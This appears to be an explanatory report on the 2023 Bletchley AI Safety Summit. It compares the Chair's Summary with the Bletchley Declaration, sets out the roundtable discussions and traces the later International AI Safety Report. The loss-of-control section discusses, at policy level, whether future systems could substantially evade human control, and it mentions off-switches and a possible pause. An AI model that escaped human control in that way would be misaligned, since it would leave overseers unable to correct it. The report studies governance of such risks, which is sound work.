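# The Chair's Summary of the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit and its roundtables

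## The summit of November 2023 and how the Chair's Summary differs from the Bletchley Declaration

The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a text on AI risks and cooperation. On the second day, the UK published its own account of the discussions, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK alone is responsible for the Chair's Summary, which is longer than the Declaration and contains several proposals that the governments did not include in it.

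### Why the UK called the summit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak decided in the summer of 2023 to hold the summit. A week after it ended, Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained the timing to MPs (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had cost a rumoured $60 million to train, and Clifford expected the models of 2024 to have received 10 to 100 times as much investment. More investment had so far produced more capable models, but neither governments nor developers could predict what a new model would be able to do, and by default a very wide range of people would get access to it.

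The UK government kept the summit's scope narrow. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the event, defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition therefore changes as models improve. The government focused on two kinds of risk: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system escapes human direction. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to forums already working on them, including the OECD and the Council of Europe.

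On 4 September 2023 the UK published five objectives:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action;
2. a process for continuing international collaboration on frontier AI safety;
3. measures that individual organisations should take to increase safety;
4. areas for joint safety research, including ways to evaluate models and new standards;
5. a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good globally.

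A discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI followed on 25 October. The government later told MPs in a written statement, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), that this paper and live demonstrations by its AI taskforce had informed the attendees. The organisers had planned for around 100 participants, but about 150 came, including heads of government, ministers, company executives, academics and people from civil society.

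### Six papers in three days

The UK published the summit's papers in this order:

- 1 November: the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The speakers are the governments, writing as "we".
- 1 November: the first set of roundtable summaries, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). These are bullet points on the first day's eight roundtables, which the UK discussed with the person who chaired each one. The UK issued them as chair of the summit and added that they were not a UK policy document.
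- 2 November: the Chair's Summary, in which the UK speaks as chair and in places for itself.
- 2 November: the testing statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The chair reports a plan for governments to test new models, and names the governments and companies in the session.
- 2 November: the statement on a scientific review of frontier AI, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Here too the UK speaks as chair and lists the countries that agreed to support the work.
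- 3 November: the second day's roundtable summaries, also the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), on the same footing as the first set.

The two main texts differ partly because the Declaration came first. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) announced it on the first day of the summit, while the talks were still going on, so it could not have been a record of them. The points people raised at Bletchley are in the Chair's Summary and the roundtable summaries.

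### The chair's summary as a diplomatic form

At most international meetings the strongest possible outcome short of a treaty is a text that all the delegations adopt. Walker and Boyer (2005), in *Multilateral Conferences and Diplomacy*, a glossary that the United Nations training institute published for new delegates, define a declaration as a formal statement of special significance by ministers or delegates, usually without legal force. A chair's summary sits below that. The chair writes down what happened, and nobody else signs. (It also differs from what Walker and Boyer call a "chairman's text", a draft that the chair puts forward for delegations to negotiate over.)

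Chairs tend to acknowledge these limits. In the *Chairman's Summary* (2009) of a World Trade Organization ministerial conference, the chair noted a wide range of views and gave only a "non-exhaustive summary" of the key points. In SAICM's *Co-Chairs' Summary*, the two chairs of a United Nations process on chemicals offered their own views of what participants had contributed.

Governments care whether a summit produces a joint declaration or only a chair's statement. Before the G20 summit of November 2025, the United States told South Africa, the host, not to issue a joint declaration and to call anything it did issue a "chair's statement", according to OPB's *G20 summit closes in South Africa after U.S. absence* (2025). South Africa issued a declaration anyway. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research institute, described a chair's statement as a weaker text in which the host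 would merely describe what the members had and had not agreed. A year later, Lee (2026), in *G20 foreign ministers to end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues*, reported that the ministers would rely on a chairman's statement because they were too divided for a joint communiqué.

The UK already had its declaration at Bletchley, so the summit doesn't fit that pattern. A closer parallel is the 2025 G7 summit in Canada. As the scholar John Kirton wrote in The Namibian, the leaders there adopted consensus declarations on particular subjects, and the host, Mark Carney, also delivered an overall chair's statement. Carney had first discussed its content with Donald Trump, who did not oppose it. A chair can therefore have tacit assent for a text that nobody signs. The UK did not mention any such consultation in the Chair's Summary.

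### Three voices in one text

The UK wrote the Chair's Summary in three voices and did not always mark where one stops.

The Chair's Summary sometimes reports what everyone accepted. It states that all the countries present welcomed the State of the Science report, and that there was "consensus" that safe frontier AI needs more proactive, risk-based and internationally collaborative action. In Walker and Boyer's account, a presiding officer may find that consensus exists, but the finding stands only if the conference accepts it. Nothing in the Chair's Summary indicates that the conference did so, so the broader claims of consensus depend on the UK's own account. The claim about the State of the Science report is better supported because the UK published a separate statement naming the countries.

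Elsewhere, the Chair's Summary reports support from only some countries, without fully listing or counting them. "Several countries" welcomed a coming review of the OECD's AI principles, and "the UK and other nations" welcomed the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty.

The third voice in the paper is the UK's own. The UK introduced the closing part, headed "A need to go further", as an overview of themes from the summit that included its own priorities, "beyond its role as Chair". It didn't mark which points were its own, so a passage there about the value of shared technical standards may reflect what participants said, a British aim, or both.

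The Chair's Summary also uses a stronger verb than the testing statement. In the testing statement, governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in their capacity to test models. The Chair's Summary of the same day says participating countries "committed", depending on their circumstances, to develop state-led evaluation. By 9 November the government was telling Parliament of a "joint agreement" on testing among an unprecedented range of attendees, without mentioning that only ten countries and the EU had been party to it. None of these descriptions is exactly false, but each is a little firmer than the one before, so the testing statement is the better guide to what governments undertook.

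### The two texts compared

In the Bletchley Declaration, "we" refers to the governments listed at the end. The Chair's Summary usually attributes views to "participants", which covers everyone at the summit, so "multiple participants suggested" could refer to ministers or professors. This is probably the most important thing to keep in mind when quoting the Summary, because it doesn't distinguish an academic's proposal at a roundtable from a government's.

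Neither text is law. When an MP asked whether the Declaration was binding, Clifford told the committee that it was a communiqué, "the sense of the countries", and created no formal obligations. The governments do make political undertakings in it, resolving to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and keep up a global dialogue. They say they look forward to meeting again in 2024. They also keep plenty of discretion, saying they will build "respective" policies and collaborate "as appropriate", and recognising that approaches may differ with national circumstances and law.

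The only new commitment in the Chair's Summary comes from its author, the UK, which promises in general terms that it "will act to progress the conclusions" of the summit. The summary otherwise repeats pledges from other papers and announcements, such as the scientific report, the testing plan and an £80 million programme on AI for development with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others.

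The two texts differ more in candour than in position on the harms that AI already causes. The Declaration lists fairness, bias, privacy and accountability among the matters to address, calls them all "critically important" and affirms the urgency of dealing with them. It then turns to frontier AI, and its closing agenda covers frontier risk. Nothing in the Declaration indicates that anyone had argued about the balance between current harms and frontier risk.

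The UK acknowledged in the Chair's Summary that participants held "a range of views" on which risks should come first. Some suggested that wider societal harms might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. In a separate passage on current risks, participants called for the same energy and urgency as for frontier risks. This differs from the UK's own introduction to the summit, which had assigned such harms to other forums.

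Clifford's evidence supports the summary on this point. Asked where agreement had been hardest to reach, he named three large questions that remained open, which were whether developers should release powerful models openly, how broadly to define safety, and what happens to countries that use AI but cannot afford to build it. He said the first had come up during the negotiation of the Declaration. The Declaration does not mention open-source models, but the UK listed them in the Chair's Summary as a matter of debate. Clifford also said that the negotiators had to keep the Declaration "relatively high-level", and he considered China's participation a huge step.

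### Which countries stood behind what

The Declaration lists the European Union and 28 countries, including both the United States and China, as well as Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, counted nine countries at the summit that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, where much of the earlier diplomacy on AI had taken place. New Zealand joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024.

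The State of the Science statement has the same list plus Mexico, which makes 29 countries, including China, and the EU. The UK gave no reason for adding Mexico.

The testing statement lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States), the EU and ten company names. Clifford spoke of nine companies, but the statement lists Google and Google DeepMind separately. It omits eighteen of the Declaration's countries, including China, India and Brazil, and all nine that CSIS singled out.

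Clifford told MPs that China had not refused to join the second day's session for "like-minded" countries. The organisers had always intended to hold such a session, and they did not invite China to it. Chinese ministers took part that day in a parallel session on the scientific report, open to all 28 countries. Clifford said the sessions were separate because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, western ones did not serve customers inside it, and intrusive security testing requires partners who already trust each other. He was defending arrangements he had helped to make, but his account fits the Chair's Summary, in which the UK attributed the testing plan to "a number of countries" and the scientific report to all 28.

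The Chair's Summary itself has no list of countries.

### The eight "more ambitious policies"

The largest difference in content is a numbered list in the middle of the Chair's Summary that the Declaration lacks. The UK government introduced the list as "more ambitious policies" that participants had discussed and would return to at later summits in South Korea and France. It comes before the UK mixes in its own priorities, so it reads as a report of the discussions. The wording of support varies a great deal from item to item.

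| | Policy | How the UK worded the support | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put voluntary commitments on a legal or regulatory footing in due course | "Multiple participants suggested" | Several backers, no consensus |
| | Set common international safety standards that scientists can measure | "There was agreement about the need" | The strongest on the list |
| 2 | Require proof of safety before deployment, in some circumstances | "It was suggested" | Unknown; possibly one person |
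| 3 | Give governments a role in testing early in a model's life, including during training | "It was suggested" | Unknown; possibly one person |
| | Develop tools to forecast a model's capabilities before training | "There was a discussion" | A topic, with no stated support |
| 4 | Set standards for how often a model may fail or surprise | None; governments "could set standards" | No backer mentioned |
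| 5 | Test safety in deployment as well as development | "There was a discussion" | A topic, with no stated support |
| | Require an infallible off-switch in critical infrastructure | None; such AI "should have" one | No backer mentioned |
| 6 | Weigh the risks of open-source models against innovation and transparency | "There was a debate" | Open disagreement |
| 7 | Act against the use of models to interfere in elections | "Several attendees raised the prospect" | Several backers |
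| 8 | Spread the benefits of AI widely and shield people from its harms | "the participants also discussed" | A topic, with no stated support |

"Agreement" appears once, for the half of the first item that says standards are needed. Only "multiple participants" supported the other half, replacing voluntary promises with law. Items 6 and 8 are questions more than policies. The grades are based on the UK's phrasing, which may understate or overstate support for an idea. That phrasing is the only evidence available, because the UK attached no names or numbers to any of the eight items.

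The list was not a British government programme either. On 8 November, six days after the government published it, Emran Mian, a senior official at the technology department, told MPs on the same committee that the government did not think an AI bill was necessary, because it had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed.

### An example: proof of safety before deployment

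The second item on the list goes well beyond the Declaration, though the UK put it tentatively. Governments would apply the principle that developers must prove models safe before deploying them, "with a presumption that they are otherwise dangerous". The UK added that the principle could cover the current generation of models or take effect once a model reached certain capability thresholds. In either case, models would have to pass "gates".

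Requiring approval before release would put the burden of uncertainty on the developer. Suppose a developer has finished a model and nobody can tell whether it would help someone plan a biological attack. Under the practice of 2023, the developer decided whether to release it. Under the testing statement, governments would ensure that outside experts examined the model first, but the statement has no provision for stopping a release, and Clifford conceded that the companies could in theory abandon the arrangement the next day. The developer could therefore release the model even if the test result was unclear. An approval requirement would hold the model back until the developer produced evidence that satisfied whoever was responsible for approving it.

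With a capability threshold, most models would have reached the market as before, and only the most powerful would have been presumed dangerous. Applied to the current generation, the principle would have covered models like GPT-4 that the public was already using, and governments would have had to demand proof that they were safe after their release.

The Declaration has nothing close to this. The governments affirm that developers of unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but they do not presume danger or claim any power over release. The closest parallel is in the roundtable summaries of 1 November. Angela McLean, the UK's Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired the roundtable on the role of scientists, where one point made was that the burden of proof on safety should remain with AI vendors. Participants also called for off-switches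 that nobody can remove, which resembles item 5. The roundtable is therefore a plausible source for both ideas, though the UK did not draw the connection. Placing the burden of proof on vendors is still a weaker idea than blocking release by default.

The argument for the proposal is the one Clifford gave for holding the summit, that developers cannot predict what their models will do and commercial pressure pushes them to release early. But the UK did not specify what would count as "proven", who would judge it, or where the threshold would lie. Participants in the testing session acknowledged that comprehensive evaluation is a complex technical challenge, and the governments wrote in the Declaration that nobody fully understands the capabilities in question. If proof means certainty, no frontier model of 2023 could have passed. Item 4 on the same list, a maximum rate at which a model may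 fail or behave unexpectedly, "measured in an observable and reproducible way", is closer to a standard that someone could apply, but the UK did not connect the two ideas.

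## What the roundtables of 1 and 2 November 2023 recorded

The eight roundtable summaries from 1 November and the three from 2 November are the most detailed official account of what people argued about at Bletchley. One includes a suggestion, absent from both the Declaration and the Chair's Summary, that some AI development might have to pause.

### How the UK compiled the summaries

The UK government set the topics of the first day's roundtables in its programme of 16 October and promised to publish conclusions from each. Delegates split into groups to discuss four kinds of risk, and later what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. Each summary therefore records a discussion among only some of the delegates. British officials also influenced the discussions. In *On the UK Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ian Hogarth, chair of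 the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, as saying that all the morning sessions began with presentations of the taskforce's work.

The organisers kept journalists out of the roundtables. UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, reported that its staff had to stay in a media centre in another building. At the end of the first day the chairs gave spoken reports on a livestream, and the UK published the written summaries that evening. It didn't say whether any participants other than the chairs had seen them.

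A bullet point in these summaries is decent evidence that a subject came up and that the UK and the chair thought the wording fair. It doesn't show who made the point, how many people agreed, or whether anyone objected, because the UK named no speakers and rarely indicated how much support an idea had. Most of the bullets are flat assertions, so it is easy to read too much into them. For example, Michael Frank of CSIS wrote that delegates "resolved" to define decisions that people should not hand to AI, but the summary states only that such decisions exist.

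Kanjun Qiu of the AI company Imbue, a participant whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thought people agreed far more than expected, but listed four disputes: when a model becomes too dangerous to release openly, when to restrict scaling, what evaluation a model needs before release, and how to divide responsibility for misinformation between model developers and social media platforms. The summaries mention debates about open release and about scaling, but mention no disagreement about evaluation or misinformation.

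### Misuse

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired the roundtable on misuse. According to the UK government's summary, GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. Participants were more worried about the next few years, since models would very likely become more capable and accurate, and more bad actors would be able to get hold of them. They noted that companies had begun to add safeguards, but said governments needed to act too, especially on testing.

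The summary gives no evidence for the word "slightly". Frank noted that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had not yet finished a study comparing what language models offer a would-be bioweapons maker with what is already on the internet. The claim depends on that comparison, because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger. In TIME's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Inflection AI, said he knew of no evidence that models of GPT-4's size presented significant catastrophic harms. That is compatible with "slightly easier", though the two statements would leave a reader with quite different levels of concern.

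Frank also noticed that the discussion of cyberattacks seemed to cover only non-state attackers. In Washington much of the concern was about China, and he thought an argument between rivals would have been awkward after the effort to invite the Chinese government.

### Unpredictable advances and open release

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on sudden leaps in capability. Frontier models could already do far more than many people had predicted a few years earlier, and with investment rising, their creators would very likely keep being surprised. Models can also connect to other systems, in so many possible combinations that it is hard to anticipate every outcome before release. Participants concluded that developers must test new models rigorously and in secure conditions, and should not rush this because of the promised benefits.

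The most specific point was about open-weight models, which the summary calls "open access". A company can restrict or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot withdraw one whose parameters people have already downloaded, even if it later discovers a dangerous ability. The summary lists transparency and research among the benefits of open access, and calls for an open discussion of how to balance these benefits against the risk of misuse.

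Yi was more doubtful in his closing remarks, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. He said his generation of computer scientists had gained a great deal from open-source operating systems such as Linux, but he questioned whether the same approach could continue with large AI models. Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice minister at the summit, called for developers to make AI available to the public on open-source terms, so chairs evidently did not always share their governments' views.

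According to Qiu, some participants thought current models were safe and that outsiders should be free to study them, while others thought even those models could give bad actors a head start. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told TIME that people in her discussions wanted to get beyond a choice between open and closed, but that they hadn't had enough opportunity at the summit to work out how.

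### Loss of control and a possible pause

Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications and information minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. The summary is reassuring about the models of 2023 because they needed a human to prompt them, generally failed when asked to plan towards a goal over time, and could do little in the real world. According to the summary, future models would probably improve in all three respects, so the reassurance does not extend to them.

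According to the Chair's Summary, current models posed no existential risk, and it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to substantially evade human control. But there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems if people misused them, controlled them badly or failed to align them with human intentions.

The boldest suggestion in any of the eleven summaries is that more substantive action "may be suitable" in the near term, including greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development or "potentially even a pause". People would continue to benefit from existing AI while researchers worked on safety. The summary does not specify which aspects of development would stop, for how long, or who would decide. It does include the main practical objection, that such measures would work only if developers complied and governments could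 prevent bad actors from getting round them.

An open letter had already called for a six-month pause in training large AI systems in March 2023, and many people in the industry had dismissed it as unenforceable. Suleyman opposed a pause on the next generation of models but told reporters at Bletchley that the industry would have to consider the question very seriously within about five years. The suggestion at Teo's roundtable shows that ministers and executives were willing to discuss a pause, but not that any government supported one. The UK left the suggestion out of the Chair's Summary the next day.

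Elon Musk listened quietly in one of the sessions on loss of control, according to an attendee quoted in Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*. Qiu remembered general agreement that current models could not escape control, and a feeling that the more likely danger over the next couple of years was people giving models too much control. Qiu also noticed almost no discussion of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, perhaps because the agents of 2023 were mediocre.

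### Risks to society

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament then at Stanford University, chaired the roundtable on the integration of frontier AI into society. Its central judgement was that known frontier AI already posed risks that were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

As remedies, participants said governments should make better use of the tools they had and clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI. Governments could use public procurement to apply their standards for evaluating AI, and they should bring a cross-section of citizens, including young people, onto bodies such as advisory boards. Evaluations of models needed to include effects on society, continue over time, and cover whole workflows as well as fixed sets of test questions. Qiu reported that researchers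 also complained that most tests examine a model alone, when in practice it may be only one step in a longer process.

### Who should act

Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, chaired the roundtable on developers, which discussed "responsible capability scaling". Under this approach, a company decides in advance what level of risk would oblige it to add safeguards as its models grow more powerful. Seven leading developers had published safety policies days earlier. According to the summary, these policies were real progress but had to develop further, and companies had to do that work "in months, not years". In the Declaration, the governments set no such deadline and only encouraged developers to be open about their plans.

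Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit: Day one review* quotes Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, describing the companies' presentations as "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". She came away wanting to regulate as fast as possible. The summary of Donelan's roundtable likewise describes company policies as "just the baseline" and states that governments still need to set standards and regulate. But the British government, in which Donelan was a minister, considered it too early to legislate.

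The other clear step beyond the Declaration came at Angela McLean's roundtable on scientists, where participants said vendors should carry the burden of proof on safety. Scientists would design the tests, vendors would have to pass them, and policymakers would use the results. The roundtable's summary also contains the strongest criticism of existing technology ("Current models are not the answer. We need better ones"). Participants called for research into new designs that are safe from the start, and warned against repeating the concentration of power that came with the internet.

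Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, chaired the discussion of national policy. Its main point was that regulation and innovation can support each other, as sometimes happens with product safety laws. Finlay later wrote, in the Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, that the participants had also resisted choosing between current and future harms. Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, chaired the roundtable on the international community. It set three priorities for the following twelve months: a shared understanding of frontier AI, a coordinated approach to safety research and evaluations, and partnerships to spread the benefits in ways that reduce global inequality.

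### The second day

British ministers chaired all three roundtables of 2 November. The UK government's summaries of them are noticeably blander, and none mentions loss of control. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, led a discussion of priorities up to 2028 that focused on opportunities, public trust and skills. Donelan led one on next steps, where the State of the Science report was described as "an important first step" and countries were to nominate members of its Expert Advisory Panel. Some ministers there worried about deepfakes and disinformation in the many elections due over the following year. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, and Donelan chaired the last, on uses of AI in areas such as cancer diagnosis, fraud prevention and flood response.

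### The dispute over priorities and invitations

The first day's summaries use "existential" in two senses, so two statements that seem to conflict can both be true. Teo's group, discussing threats to humanity, said current models "do not present an existential risk". Schaake's group said they pose an existential threat to democratic institutions and rights, a pointed choice of word. Frank recounts that the US vice president, Kamala Harris, used it in a similar way in a speech at the American embassy that day. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

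In the Chair's Summary, the UK government softened the claim that risks "are an existential threat" to "suggestions" that societal risks "may" pose an "urgent" threat.

Critics had been calling for attention to present harms since before the summit opened. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO, sent Rishi Sunak an open letter that the TUC, the UK's trade union confederation, had helped to coordinate. They called the summit a "missed opportunity" and a closed event too concerned with speculation about remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They said algorithms were already getting people fired and unfairly profiling them for loans.

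Twelve civil society organisations and individuals at the summit, including Schaake, made a related argument in the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), published on the first day by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws and require independent testing, and argued that societies without institutions to deal with current problems would be unprepared for future ones. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute complained in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023) that the narrow focus had in effect ignored a decade of research on the harms of existing AI.

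Another complaint concerned the power of large companies. On the second day, Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group, told government leaders and executives that the push for ever larger models increases demand for chips, cloud computing and data that only a few companies control (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). She called herself one of "woefully few" civil society voices in the room. Felipe Thomaz, a marketing professor at Oxford, went further, describing the summit and that week's US executive order on AI as a lobbying triumph for the biggest developers, because governments would now have to approve new models before release. That overstates what happened at Bletchley, since the testing statement gave nobody the power to block a release. Kak's argument doesn't depend on that mistake, and big companies could gain from the attention paid to frontier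 AI whether or not the risks are real.

The guest list partly supports the critics. The UK government named 46 organisations under academia and civil society, against 40 companies, industry bodies and similar organisations, so business did not outnumber everyone else. But most of the 46 were universities and research institutes, and none was a trade union. None of the eleven roundtable summaries mentions jobs or workers. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked in TIME why the civil society delegates were mostly American and British. An anonymous source told ITPro Today that Harris's office had helped to get civil society leaders invited.

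Matt Clifford said in October that places were scarce and that only companies "building the most powerful models" would attend, so that they would face proper scrutiny (UKTN, 2023). The principle was reasonable, but the final list also included Sony, Salesforce and Palantir, which are hard to reconcile with it.

The Chair's Summary responds that addressing frontier risks and addressing existing harms are "not mutually exclusive". Clifford similarly told reporters that the summit was about next year's models and that people overstated the distinction between short and long term. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had called for a pause, thought the argument was starting to "melt away" because people worried about extinction needed allies to get any safety standards at all.

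The most useful evidence in the summit's defence probably comes from Schaake's comments in *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, since she had publicly shared the critics' concerns. She concluded afterwards that the programme had given "a lot of room" to discrimination, disinformation and the power of companies. She had chaired the session on those subjects, which may have influenced her view, but Kak also told TIME that the organisers seemed to have widened the scope at a late stage, and welcomed the change.

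Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the summit, but not a focus on extinction, in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that the alternative to Bletchley was no summit at all, rather than a better one, and a repeat of the mistake of building the internet without security in mind. He counted himself among the "securo-pragmatists", who see AI as a set of separate and manageable problems, and he shared the critics' fear of hype. He wrote that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while paying less attention to the software flaws behind everyday theft and disruption.

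Martin's concern was how to divide limited effort, and the phrase "not mutually exclusive" doesn't address that question. A government that cares about both kinds of risk still has to decide where to send its researchers. The discussions at Bletchley covered a wide range of topics, but the testing plan and the scientific report were both about frontier AI.

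## From the "State of the Science" report to the International AI Safety Report, 2023 to 2026

The UK set clearer terms for the State of the Science report than for any other outcome of Bletchley, specifying who would produce it, what it would cover and when it was due. By December 2026 Yoshua Bengio and a growing team of scientists had published an interim report, two full reports and two shorter updates. They had kept to most of the terms, but had changed the scope twice and lost the formal backing of the United States.

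### The terms of 2 November 2023

The UK government chose Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the report. A group of leading academics would support him, and the UK would provide the secretariat. An Expert Advisory Panel would include representatives from the attending countries and other partners. The scientists would summarise existing research on frontier AI and identify priorities for further work, but would not produce new studies or recommend policies. They had to publish the report before the next AI safety summit.

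Governments with very different views on regulation could accept these terms, because a literature review committed them to nothing.

Three months later the UK announced the panel's 32 members and published working principles. According to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, these drew on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science. The writers must explain where experts disagree and why, and they can note dissenting views if they fail to reach consensus (UK government, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, 2024). The interim report has a page for "Differing views", but the two full reports don't, so readers have to look for the disagreements in the main text.

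### What the scientists delivered

| Publication | Date | Experts involved | Who nominated the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| Two Key Updates | 15 October and 25 November 2025 | More than 100 across the project | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
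| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

The 30 countries were the 29 in the 2 November statement plus New Zealand. The expert totals include panel members and senior advisers, who commented on drafts but didn't write them. The writing group had 16 members for the interim report and more than 30 by 2026.

The UK met its deadline only with the interim report, which came out just before the Seoul summit of May 2024. The full report followed eight months later, ahead of the Paris summit. The UK had announced these two stages in February 2024, but the original terms had not mentioned an interim version.

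The UK still provides most of the secretariat through the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body launched at Bletchley and later renamed the AI Security Institute. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, provides the rest. In the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the UK agreed to continue in this role until the participating countries found a suitable long-term international home. A year later they had evidently not found one, since nine of the secretariat's fourteen members worked for AISI and the Crown still owned the report's copyright.

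The chair and his writers had the final say over the text. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, wrote that it had been important to him that the UK agreed to their complete independence. The UK later overstated this independence by claiming that there had been "no industry or government influence over the content". Panel members, several of them civil servants, commented on the drafts, as did companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers could reject these comments, but any they accepted influenced the content.

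### From frontier AI to general-purpose AI, and partway back

The UK dropped the name "State of the Science" in February 2024. The interim report was titled the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and by January 2025 this had changed to the *International AI Safety Report*.

The interim report also replaced "frontier AI" with "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The scope changed less than the new term suggests, because the report concentrated on systems at least as capable as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. These were the most advanced systems of early 2024 and would have counted as frontier AI at Bletchley. Bengio explained that the writers chose this focus because they had little time, and because these systems were progressing fastest and their risks were less well understood.

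The interim report covers a much wider range of risks than the summit's agenda did. It includes bias and mass automation, which the summit's organisers had left to other forums, as well as privacy, copyright, environmental damage and the concentration of AI development in a few companies and countries. Critics of the narrow agenda at Bletchley therefore got much of what they wanted from the summit's main scientific product.

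In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope again, to "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but kept the effects on jobs. They argued that rigorous analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a new UN panel, were covering the broader concerns.

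Market concentration also lost its own section and got less room in the report. This is a little odd, because on the day of publication the report's chair, Bengio, told the AI news site Transformer that people were paying too little attention to the use of AI to build monopolies or entrench political power (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*). Amba Kak had made a similar complaint about big companies at Bletchley.

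### Why a yearly report was too slow

The writers finished the first full report on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done far better than any earlier model on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. So Bengio (2025) added a note at the front of the *International AI Safety Report*, asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

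The problem got worse over the following months. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl described what had changed by October 2025:

- On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, the best score had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year.
- On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, it had gone from about 10% to about 25%.
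- Between January and August, the length of software and research tasks that the best systems could finish half the time had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours, measured by how long a person would need.

Most of this came from new training methods for reasoning that did not require larger training runs, so someone who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed it.

Bengio's team responded with Key Updates, short reports on particular developments. The first, published in October 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, published in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a page last revised on 1 June 2026, mentions only these two. No further update or third edition seems to have been published or scheduled as of December 2026. Ten months without an update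 is hard to defend if yearly reports were too slow in 2025.

### The United States leaves the panel

The United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce for the interim report and the first full report. It kept its panel seat for a while after the change of president in January 2025. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a list of panel members updated in July 2025, includes another Commerce official, Abby Warren. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) still counted 30 countries in the second Key Update.

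The panel list in the 2026 report has 29 countries and is missing the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. It isn't clear whether the United States objected to the content or was simply withdrawing from international agreements, as it withdrew from the World Health Organization that January.

PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the official press release, makes the change easy to miss. It refers to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is true only because the 29 countries plus the EU, the OECD and the UN make 32.

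The loss had little effect on the science. Academics from Stanford, MIT and Harvard helped write the 2026 report, and OpenAI joined the American companies that reviewed it. But the UK expects panel members to share and promote the findings in their own countries, and most of the leading developers are in the United States.

### Three judgements of 2023 against later evidence

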